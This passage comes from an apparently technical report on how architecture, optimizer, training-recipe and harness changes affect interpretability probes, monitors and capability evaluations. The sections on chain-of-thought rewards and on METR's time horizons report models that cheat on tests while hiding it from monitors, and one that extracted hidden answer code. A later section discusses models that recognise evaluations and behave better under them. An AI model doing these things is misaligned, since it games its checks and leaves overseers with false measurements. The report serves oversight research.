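The studies disagree partly because they examined different activities of an expert. Herbst and colleagues based their labels on an expert's strongest contributions, which can look consistent even if the expert does unrelated work elsewhere. Zhuo and colleagues sampled from all the features an expert dominated, so they were more likely to find a second subject.

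Changing the route tests more directly whether these roles matter. Athmaram and colleagues did this in Qwen3-30B-A3B by raising the router scores of chosen experts. When they forced a colon from a type annotation onto the path for colons in clock times, the share of digits in the following text rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. A path for religion made religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their probability was still only 0.8% and the text hardly changed.

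These experiments show that a path can influence the output, but not that the model normally depends on it. When Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that the model had chosen itself, they found no reliable loss specific to that expert's concept. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a larger effect in a different model, where removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. A developer should therefore test an expert's label by intervening on the same model before relying on it.

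### Dictionaries that use the router's choice

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so analysts can use it in place of a feed-forward block when they trace a circuit. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, it has to imitate many networks instead of one. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) tested whether it helps to give the transcoder information about which experts ran.

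Each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B had its own dictionary of 512 features. For each token, only the dictionaries of the eight chosen experts are used, and each can contribute up to four features. The table shows the share of variance in the experts' outputs explained by this arrangement and by three alternatives.

| Arrangement of the dictionaries | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
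|---|---|---|
| One per expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| One per router rank, same total number of features | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| One per router rank, same number of features available per token | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| One per expert, with the experts' identities shuffled | 0.387 | 0.118 |

With one dictionary per rank, the first dictionary handles whichever expert got the highest score, the second handles whichever got the second-highest, and so on. Both tools, especially the transcoder, worked better when they had information about the expert's identity. The shuffled transcoder is too weak a comparison to support much of a conclusion, because its dictionaries had no information about which of the eight experts they were supposed to predict.

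Some of the gain may come simply from the experts' small size. Each expert computes its output from 704 internal numbers, so its outputs occupy at most a quarter of the stream's 2,816 dimensions, and knowing the expert narrows the range of possible outputs. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the gain this explains. They also did not test whether people can interpret the features, or whether the model still works with the transcoder in place. Even the best transcoder left 57% of the variance unexplained after a short training run. The study did not compare its design with an ordinary autoencoder on the summed output, which Zhuo and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that existing autoencoder methods fail on MoE models.

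Results from tracing tools can also be hard to interpret. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built attribution graphs, which map the internal units that influenced an answer, for 23 short prompts on MoE models. Most of the influence came from a few experts, but across layers 25 to 29 the pruning step removed every unit that belonged to a routed expert. The paper suggests that routed experts may matter less in some layers, or that the method may be at fault, in which case an analyst who trusted the graph would wrongly leave those experts out of the circuit.

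### Patching when the route changes

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, patching an activation can change the router scores in later layers, so the result may combine the effect of the new activation with the effect of using different experts.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one active expert in each of two or three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B while the models answered multiple-choice questions. At least one other layer then switched experts in 91.5% of cases in Qwen and 83.5% in Gemma. These rates could be different for the usual kind of patch, which copies an activation from another prompt.

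Testing every possible patch takes a lot of compute, so analysts often use gradients to predict which ones will have the largest effects. A gradient describes smooth changes and misses the jump when one expert replaces another. Xu and colleagues compared a gradient method's predictions with the measured effects, first with free routing and then with later layers forced to use the same experts as in the unedited run. Effects and prediction errors are measured as changes in the score gap between two answers.

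| | Qwen, free | Qwen, frozen | Gemma, free | Gemma, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Average prediction error | 0.055 | 0.0002 | 0.122 | 0.001 |
| Share of the five largest effects found | 63% | 100% | 78% | 98% |

With free routing, the gradient method misses more than a third of the most important edits in Qwen without any sign of failure. Using 20 gradient samples instead of five hardly reduced the error. Xu and colleagues' method, which also estimates the effect of later switches, found 79% of the largest effects in Qwen and 83% in Gemma. For now, it takes more compute than running the edits directly.

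Freezing the experts looks like an easy solution, since the average effect keeps over 90% of its size. But individual effects change a good deal. The free and frozen results for the same edit differed by an average of 0.058 in Qwen, more than half the size of the average effect, and by 0.123 in Gemma, almost a third. An analyst should therefore measure both:

1. Run the model without the patch and record the experts it chooses for each token.
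2. Apply the patch with free routing, and record the effect and the layers that switch experts.
3. Apply the patch again with the later experts frozen, but let their weights adjust.
4. Compare the two effects. The free run shows what the patch does to the real model, and a large gap means that the expert switches belong in the account of the circuit.

Freezing the experts also changes how the rest of the computation responds, so the gap does not measure exactly how much of the effect comes from routing.

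Analysts who force a particular expert to run also have to control its weight. Athmaram and colleagues found that the clock-time intervention failed on OLMoE, where digits stayed at 4% of the text. Unlike Qwen, OLMoE does not rescale the chosen experts' weights to add up to one, so the intervention raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. When the researchers kept the original total, digits rose to 28%, so the same idea worked on the second model with different settings.

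### A design with readable outputs

In a standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, the chosen experts all write to the same coordinates, so their contributions mix. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained models in which each of 768 experts reads the whole vector but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates. The router chooses 38 experts per token.

To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate from passages where it was strongly active, then scored the description on new passages. Mankash and colleagues corrected for vague descriptions that fit almost anything:

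specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

where r is the score of the correct description and q is the score of a description borrowed from another coordinate. The new design scored 0.523, a dense model 0.375 and a standard MoE model 0.268. A sparse autoencoder on the dense model scored 0.489, so the new design's own coordinates were about as readable as features that normally require a separate tool.

The standard MoE model's last place doesn't necessarily contradict Herbst and colleagues, who examined neurons inside an expert, whereas Mankash and colleagues examined the sum of the experts' outputs. A developer who moves from a dense model to a standard MoE may find clearer units within the experts but less readable coordinates in the layer's output.

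The new design achieved only about 15% of the standard MoE's improvement over the dense model. Its prediction loss was 2.417, against 2.452 for the dense model and 2.22 for the standard MoE, which used 3% more computation and a third more parameters.

Mankash and colleagues also tested a small safety tool that read 15 coordinates to detect requests about building explosives and added a fixed steering pattern when it detected one. With the tool, the model's next token began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. On the dense model, the equivalent tool triggered refusals for 2 hazardous requests and no harmless ones. The test covered only one kind of hazard, used requests built from templates, and did not check the rest of the reply.

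### How far the results reach

The experiments are better evidence that MoE models need adapted tools than that they cannot be interpreted. Gradient-based patching is the clearest case of a tool that breaks. Knowing which experts ran helps with dictionaries and may help with circuits, but the benefit depends on the MoE design. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, Athmaram and colleagues could not raise the probability of religious words above the level of a random path.

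The evidence does not cover the largest deployed models. The dictionary and patching experiments used models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 to 4 billion are active per token, and the wide-expert model has 274 million in total. Ye and colleagues included a model with 106 billion parameters, but they studied its routing and did not test a safety tool. Herbst and colleagues lacked the computing resources to include DeepSeek-V3. They expect their findings to hold there because it uses a similarly small share of its experts, but a monitor's error rate on that model would still have to be measured.

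## Retesting after a new optimizer or training recipe

A developer can also keep the architecture the same and change how the model learns its weights, for example by switching optimizers. The weights may then store information differently. Adam and its variant AdamW have been the standard optimizers for language models for about a decade, but some developers now use Muon, including DeepSeek, which trained its V4 models with it. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Muon as nearly twice as fast.

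### How Adam and Muon update the weights

Each training step starts with the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the prediction error would rise if that weight grew slightly. For each weight matrix W, both optimizers average the gradients of recent steps into a matrix M. Adam also keeps a running average S of the squared gradients and updates every weight separately:

W ← W − η M / (√S + ε)

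η sets the step size, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division is done separately for each weight, so a weight whose gradient is always small moves about as far as one whose gradient is always large.

Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Any matrix M equals a product P D Qᵀ, where P and Q contain perpendicular directions and D contains a strength for each direction, known as a singular value. Muon orthogonalizes the update, which means setting all the nonzero strengths to one:

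W ← W − η P Qᵀ

Suppose the first gradient for a two-by-two weight matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This gradient combines a pattern of strength 4 along the direction (1, 1) with one of strength 2 along (1, −1). Adam ignores the sizes of the entries and changes all four weights equally, so its update has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and contains only the first pattern. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and contains both patterns in equal amounts.

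If we rotate the coordinate axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 2), and Adam changes only the two weights on the diagonal. Translated back to the original axes, this update differs from the earlier one, so what Adam learns depends on the choice of axes. Muon's learning does not depend on the axes in this example because its update is the same in both cases.

### Outlier coordinates

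Tim Dettmers found that some residual stream coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In principle, no coordinate should stand out, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah at Anthropic (2023), investigated the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the model's 1,280 coordinates had outliers.

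Elhage and colleagues first replaced the model's normalisation with a version that treats all coordinates alike, and the outliers remained. They then tested whether rounding errors caused the outliers by training a model whose layers used different axes from its residual stream. The model learned just as well, but the outliers appeared only along the axes that the layers used. This left Adam as the most likely cause, though the researchers called that conclusion provisional.

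In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a model with 12 million parameters. SGD applies the gradient without rescaling each entry. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and rises when a few values are extreme, exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so it is not a practical replacement.

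Muon is practical, but it doesn't remove the outliers by itself. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 0.04 with Muon plus two architecture changes: a single scale for all coordinates in the normalisation, and extra matrices next to the embedding and unembedding. Every other Muon version was between 67 and 1,575. Even the one that didn't use Adam for any weights had a value of 361, so the optimizer is evidently not the only cause at this size.

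Other results are mixed too. *S2D* (2026) reports large outliers under both AdamW and Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that fine-tuning with Muon gave lower kurtosis than AdamW on four benchmarks but slightly higher on at least one other.

These studies were mostly about quantization, because one extreme value forces a coarse scale on all the others. None of them tested a safety tool, but extreme values could also affect sparse autoencoders. In an activation vector of 1,280 numbers, a single coordinate 20 times as large as each of the others makes up 24% of the squared length. A sparse autoencoder that minimises squared error can therefore reduce its error a lot by reproducing that coordinate, whatever it represents. According to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), such coordinates mostly help to predict common words. Removing them might help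 an autoencoder, but it would also change the scale of the activations, so a developer would have to reset alarm thresholds and steering strengths.

### Which features a model learns

The optimizer also affects how many directions the model uses. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained GPT-2-small on the same text with AdamW and with Muon. They measured the stable rank of each weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with 100 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 100. The average stable rank was 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon. AdamW also produced sparser activations, with more of each vector's magnitude in a few coordinates. That doesn't make AdamW models easier to analyze with sparse autoencoders, because these look for sparse features along any direction, not just along coordinates.

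Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that this wider spread could help probes. They trained two image classifiers (11 and 22 million parameters) and two GPT-2 models (124 and 354 million) with each optimizer, keeping the architecture, data and training budget the same. The Muon models performed better on corrupted images and text. They then fitted a linear decoder to each layer and measured by how much the correct answer outscored the others. This margin was larger with Muon than with Adam at nearly every layer.

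In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found a disadvantage in learning all patterns at once. In simple linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and then weaker ones, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate. They call gradient descent's tendency a simplicity bias, and they tested what happens without it.

In one test, researchers used either SGD or Muon to train networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each training image also had a bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. On images where the handwriting and the pixel indicated different digits, the SGD-trained network mostly followed the handwriting and the Muon-trained one mostly followed the pixel. But which network did better depended on the data. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the SGD-trained network relied on it more and the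 Muon-trained one did better.

Another test had seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source encoded the same four numbers in its own way, and training covered only 14 of the 49 source-channel combinations. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35. The network trained with the simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly but failed on those 35, because it had memorised each training combination separately. Dragutinović and colleagues report a similar failure in a two-layer transformer.

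A large model that learned this way might represent harmful intent separately in English, French and code, in which case a probe fitted on English would miss it in the other two. This is speculative, since the networks were tiny and the main comparison was with SGD, which hardly anyone uses for language models. Still, developers who switch to Muon have a reason to test refitted probes on kinds of input left out of the fitting. Ruan and colleagues' larger leads do not rule out the problem, because a probe can separate familiar examples by a wide margin and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

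The evidence on how well Muon models adapt to new tasks also conflicts. Ruan and colleagues found that they adapt better than Adam models, while Liu and colleagues found that Muon lost its advantage in fine-tuning on maths. The amount of pretraining may explain the difference. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared the two optimizers on models with 60 million parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW on all four fine-tuning datasets up to a certain amount of pretraining data, but AdamW was better beyond it, even though Muon had the lower pretraining loss throughout. A comparison of safety tools on briefly trained models could also reverse with more pretraining.

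### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of safety probes, sparse autoencoders or refusal training on language models that differ only in their optimizer. Ruan and colleagues come closest, but their decoders did not look for safety properties. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) has a design that researchers could adapt. It trains the same model to the same validation loss with different optimizers, then compares how much accuracy each version loses through quantization. A version for safety tools would need these steps:

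1. Pretrain one architecture on the same data with AdamW and with Muon until both reach the same loss, using three random seeds for each.
2. Put each of the six models through the same post-training twice, once with each optimizer. The twelve results would separate the effect of the pretraining optimizer from the effect of switching optimizers between stages.
3. Fit probes and autoencoders to each model by the same recipe. Score the probes on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input, including their false alarms at a fixed threshold, and check refusals on prompts that were not in the training data.
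4. Compare the differences between optimizers with the differences between seeds.

If models trained with different optimizers differed no more than models trained with different seeds, developers could keep their methods and refit the tools. Muon usually reaches a given loss with less data, so developers would also need to compare the models after training on equal amounts of data.

This design tests methods for fitting tools, not tools that have already been fitted. The old probes would fail on all the new models whichever optimizer was used, because even models that differ only in random seed have different internal coordinates. To test fitted tools, researchers could continue training one checkpoint with each optimizer and apply the same frozen probes to both results.

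### The same behaviour, taught in different ways

Researchers often validate interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a fault or an odd habit. If a tool finds the planted habit, they count this as evidence that it would find a real one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled post-training comparison that tested whether the result depends on how the model learned the habit.

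They built 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. One habit was to repeat false facts about baking cakes, another to favour Italian food, and a third to mention submarines in military contexts. They taught each habit in several ways:

- fine-tuning on sample conversations that show it
- fine-tuning on synthetic documents, such as news articles, that contain it indirectly
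- direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one of two answers
- "integrated" DPO, which works the habit into the preference data of OLMo's original post-training

The first three came in versions with and without unrelated data, making seven methods in total. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. With a few exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of the integrated version's.

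They also distilled 96 more models, each from a teacher with the habit to a student built on the other base model. One tool they tested was the activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. They gave it the difference between the altered and original models' activations on prompts unrelated to the habit. Another language model then guessed the habit from the descriptions. The table shows how often the guess was right.

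| How the model learned the habit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained with separate DPO | 6.0% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained with integrated DPO | 4.8% |

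An auditor who validated the oracle on ordinary model organisms would greatly overestimate its chance of finding a habit that a student model learned through distillation. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct fine-tuning leaves traces of unnatural training data, whereas distillation exposes the student to the habit only in its teacher's normal style.

The logit lens gave equally uneven results when applied to the same activation differences. At OLMo's last layer, the total probability on submarine-related words was 3.4% for integrated DPO and 68.7% for fine-tuning on conversations alone. One layer earlier, integrated DPO had the higher total, at 1.2% compared with 0.3%. A developer who changes the training method therefore can't assume that the best layer stays the same.

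These figures also depend on comparing the altered models with the original. When the lens was applied to the altered models alone, the total at the last layer never exceeded about 0.001%. Developers should keep the checkpoint from before each training stage, since an audit may be much weaker without it.

Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers tested this only on the cake habit, which was hard to detect anyway. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Changing the architecture from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training methods were easiest to detect.

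The comparison used small models with harmless habits, and a large model's tendency to deceive might leave clearer or fainter traces. Still, the comparison shows that changing only the training method can invalidate a detection rate. A developer who tests auditing tools on model organisms should train those organisms with the recipe used for the product, including any distillation.

### Fitted tools after fine-tuning

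Probes and autoencoders fitted before post-training sometimes fail afterwards. *The Model Organism Lottery* tests whether a ready-made autoencoder can find something the model learned after the autoencoder was fitted. Szablewski and colleagues applied a published autoencoder with 16,384 features for Gemma 3 1B to twelve fine-tuned versions of the model and looked for active features whose labels matched the planted habit.

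On general prompts, only one version scored above the noise level, and barely (0.062 against 0.057). On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models scored above it. The autoencoder helped mainly when the analyst already knew where to look. Without an autoencoder retrained on each altered model, one can't tell whether fine-tuning made the original autoencoder outdated or the method was too weak from the start. Either way, failing to find anything new with an old autoencoder is poor evidence that fine-tuning added nothing new.

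The choice of fine-tuning optimizer may also affect old tools. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-2 with the same optimizer used in pretraining caused less forgetting for the same gain on a new task. They also got the best results on Llama-2-7B with AdamW, which Meta had used to pretrain it. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) likewise found in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that fine-tuning Adam-pretrained models with Muon disrupts their pretrained knowledge, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, narrowed the gap between the optimizers.

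An old probe works only if the pretrained representations stay roughly where they were, so the same disruption would probably harm it too, though neither study measured this. Many of Duan's probes got worse after light LoRA updates, so using LoRA doesn't guarantee that old tools will still work. Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate could cause less forgetting than LoRA while the model learned as much. Developers should therefore retest even after a LoRA update, and be especially careful after switching optimizers between stages. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, which a probe's score would not show.

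### Rewards that make written reasoning less informative

Reinforcement learning can make a model's chain of thought unusable for monitoring. Results from earlier experiments conflicted on when this happens. In some, models learned to disguise their reasoning, while in others the text stayed readable despite pressure to change it.

The outcome seems to depend on how compatible two parts of the reward are. The output reward depends only on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, while the chain-of-thought reward depends only on the text of the reasoning. A developer can try to predict the effect before training by asking whether text that earns a high chain-of-thought reward could still accurately describe the reasoning that earns a high output reward.

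Suppose a model can pass the tests most easily by cheating, and a monitor penalises it whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The two rewards conflict, because the model loses reward if it honestly describes the strategy that scores highest. Models trained this way tend to keep cheating and stop writing about it. Rewarding the model for reasoning in capital letters creates no conflict, since it can write its plan to cheat in capitals. Some rewards for the text, such as rewarding sound reasoning steps, can improve both the text and the answer.

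Experiments on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and inserting a backdoor into code, fit these predictions. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other rewards. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier models never learned to disguise their reasoning.

In the coin-flip task, a conflict arose without any monitor. A penalty for long reasoning led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. Developers may add such a penalty simply to save compute, so they should measure monitorability again whenever they do.

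The prediction assumes that the chain of thought is informative to begin with and that the model needs it for the task. It also requires the developer to know which strategies the output reward favours, so the prediction will not cover conflicts created by unforeseen ways of cheating.

Developers can also reward the chain of thought by accident, for instance by showing the reasoning to a grader that should see only the answer. The average monitorability score may not reveal the damage, as Redwood Research illustrates with a hypothetical model. The developer should therefore retest the tasks where the model could gain by cheating and the grader would have penalized it for admitting to it. The best comparison is a checkpoint from before the faulty training, tested on the same tasks with the same monitor.

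## Repeating capability and behaviour evaluations

Capability and behaviour evaluations seem unaffected by the design changes that break probes and circuits. They use only a model's inputs and outputs, so evaluators can run the same maths problems or simulated office tasks on a transformer, a hybrid, a looped model or a text diffusion model without refitting anything.

An evaluation tests a model together with a harness and a scoring rule. The harness is the program that gives the model its tasks, runs its software tools and decides how much of its earlier work it can see. The scoring rule turns what the model did into a number. That number describes the deployed model only if the harness draws out the model's full ability, the scoring rule still measures what it used to, the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, and the tested settings match the deployed ones. A design change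 can break any of these assumptions even if the test questions stay the same.

### Two harnesses, one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

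Those two scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. The table shows the scores at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness also changes how much reasoning effort appears to affect the score. With the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score, so an evaluator would conclude that the model needs a lot of reasoning to play these games. With the adapter, effort hardly changes the score, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences.

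OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found a similar effect in Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

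OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its explanation is plausible. It trains its models to keep their reasoning through a long task, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex run them that way. A harness that removes that reasoning tests the model in a condition it was not trained for, which lowers the score without producing an error.

ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapter's results matter more for dangerous capabilities, since users and attackers will have those features. But the adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so an outside evaluator has less to read.

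Mixing harnesses can distort a comparison between a model and its successor. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The improvement is still very large, but a developer who relied on the mismatched scores would attribute about 37 extra percentage points to the new model.

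### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, mainly measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

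The result depends on what one does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model faces 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (six of twelve) if the evaluator drops the tasks where it cheated. For a model that never cheats, all three rules give the same result, so the choice of rule may not have mattered when the developer validated the evaluation on an older model.

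None of the rules shows how well the model would perform without cheating. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it properly without the shortcut, so counting it as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting it as a success credits the model with skills it didn't show. Leaving it out left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

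METR also suspects that the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. The developer therefore can't treat the cheating rate as a fixed property of the model, and has to keep the wording the same when comparing two versions.

Refusals cause a similar problem in tests of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 60 multiple-choice questions on practical problems in making biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33% when refusals counted as wrong and 90.00% when they counted as correct, so the scoring rule determined whether it crossed the threshold. OpenAI uses the second score as a cautious upper bound on performance in the test. Some scores that count refusals as correct rose sharply from earlier models, which OpenAI attributes mostly to safety training that made Astra refuse more, not to greater ability.

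OpenAI identifies the refusals with probes. If these read the model's activations, as most probes do, the evaluation's score depends on a fitted tool that a design change can invalidate, even though the evaluation seems to need only text.

### Models that can compute more in use than in the test

A looped model may use a variable amount of computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes this as a main purpose of recent looped designs, since an operator can run more loops on harder inputs instead of having the model write more reasoning. An evaluation at eight loops is therefore weak evidence of the most the model can do at 32 loops.

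The looped model Huginn shows how much a model's capability can change with the number of loops it runs. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained it for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), using a random number of loops, 32 on average and occasionally far more. It has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it, so it does 132 layers' worth of computation at 32 loops and 260 at 64. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it solved none at one loop and 42.1% at 32, under the more lenient of two ways of reading its answers. A version with averaged weights reached 47.2% at 64 loops, though some of that gain may come from the averaging.

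An evaluator might hope to raise the number of loops until the score levels off and treat that score as the limit. Huginn's results on OpenBookQA, a four-choice science quiz, show why this is risky:

| Loops | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18.6% | 22.0% | 24.0% | 38.8% |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. The first two doublings barely raised the score, so the evaluator could have concluded that the model couldn't do the task, but the third added nearly 15 points.

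The point where scores level off also depends on the prompt. On a set of harder science questions, Huginn stopped improving at about 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, at about 20 with one example, and at about 32 with 25 to 50. A limit found with short prompts therefore doesn't apply to long ones.

Ordinary models can also use more computation, by writing more reasoning or making more attempts. Longer reasoning is visible in the transcript and the bill, but the text doesn't show how many loops a model ran. An outside evaluator who tests a looped model through an API has to rely on the developer to report that number. If the weights are public, anyone can change the loop count.

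The number of loops is not the only setting that operators can change without retraining. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn also works in these ways:

- It can stop looping on a token once another loop would barely change the prediction.
- It can store only a few loops' keys and values and overwrite the older ones.
- It can start each token from the final internal state of the previous token, instead of from a random one.

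The second and third settings can let computation that isn't written out as text carry over from token to token, which removes the fixed limit on opaque serial depth. An ordinary quality test would not reveal this. On a conversation benchmark, Huginn scored 5.63 with standard settings and 5.86 with four shared cache slots.

A model can also run more loops in testing than it does in use. Ouro models can use fewer loops on easy tokens, but the software that Wang and colleagues used to run them doesn't support this, so every token in their experiments went through all the loops. Their results may not apply to an Ouro model that stops early.

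More loops don't always make a model much more capable. Doubling Ouro's loops hardly improved its success rates. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that when Huginn was told not to write out its reasoning, extra loops did not make up for the missing text on GSM8K. Each loop also costs money, adds to the response time and, in standard implementations, takes up more memory. This limits how many loops most users will run, but a well-funded attacker could accept the expense and delay for a single important task.

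A developer can turn the test into a bound for its own service by capping the number of loops in software and testing at that cap. A model with public weights has no such cap, so the developer can only report the highest setting it tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It can make behaviour evaluations unreliable, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. If awareness grew predictably with model size, developers could estimate how much to trust an evaluation of a larger successor.

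*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that evaluation awareness increases predictably with model size. The study trained probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the probes' accuracy rose with size along a power law. But it left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the pattern, on the grounds that their training data may have contained benchmarks. The largest Gemma 3 model didn't follow it either.

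In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes of Qwen 2.5 and with Gemma 2, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment.

| Model | Best probe's AUC | Position of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
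| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |

With 400 test prompts, AUC differences below about 0.07 could be chance, so the order of the larger Qwen models means little. The decline in Gemma 2 is too large to be chance, and it contradicts a universal power law. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

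Neither study measures whether a model acts on the difference. A probe may separate the two kinds of prompt by their style alone, and the two Qwen models with the best probe scores did no better than guessing when Manek asked them. The results do show that the best layer can move from the end of the network to the beginning as the models in a family get larger, so a developer who uses such a probe to check for evaluation awareness would have to search all the layers again after a change of scale.

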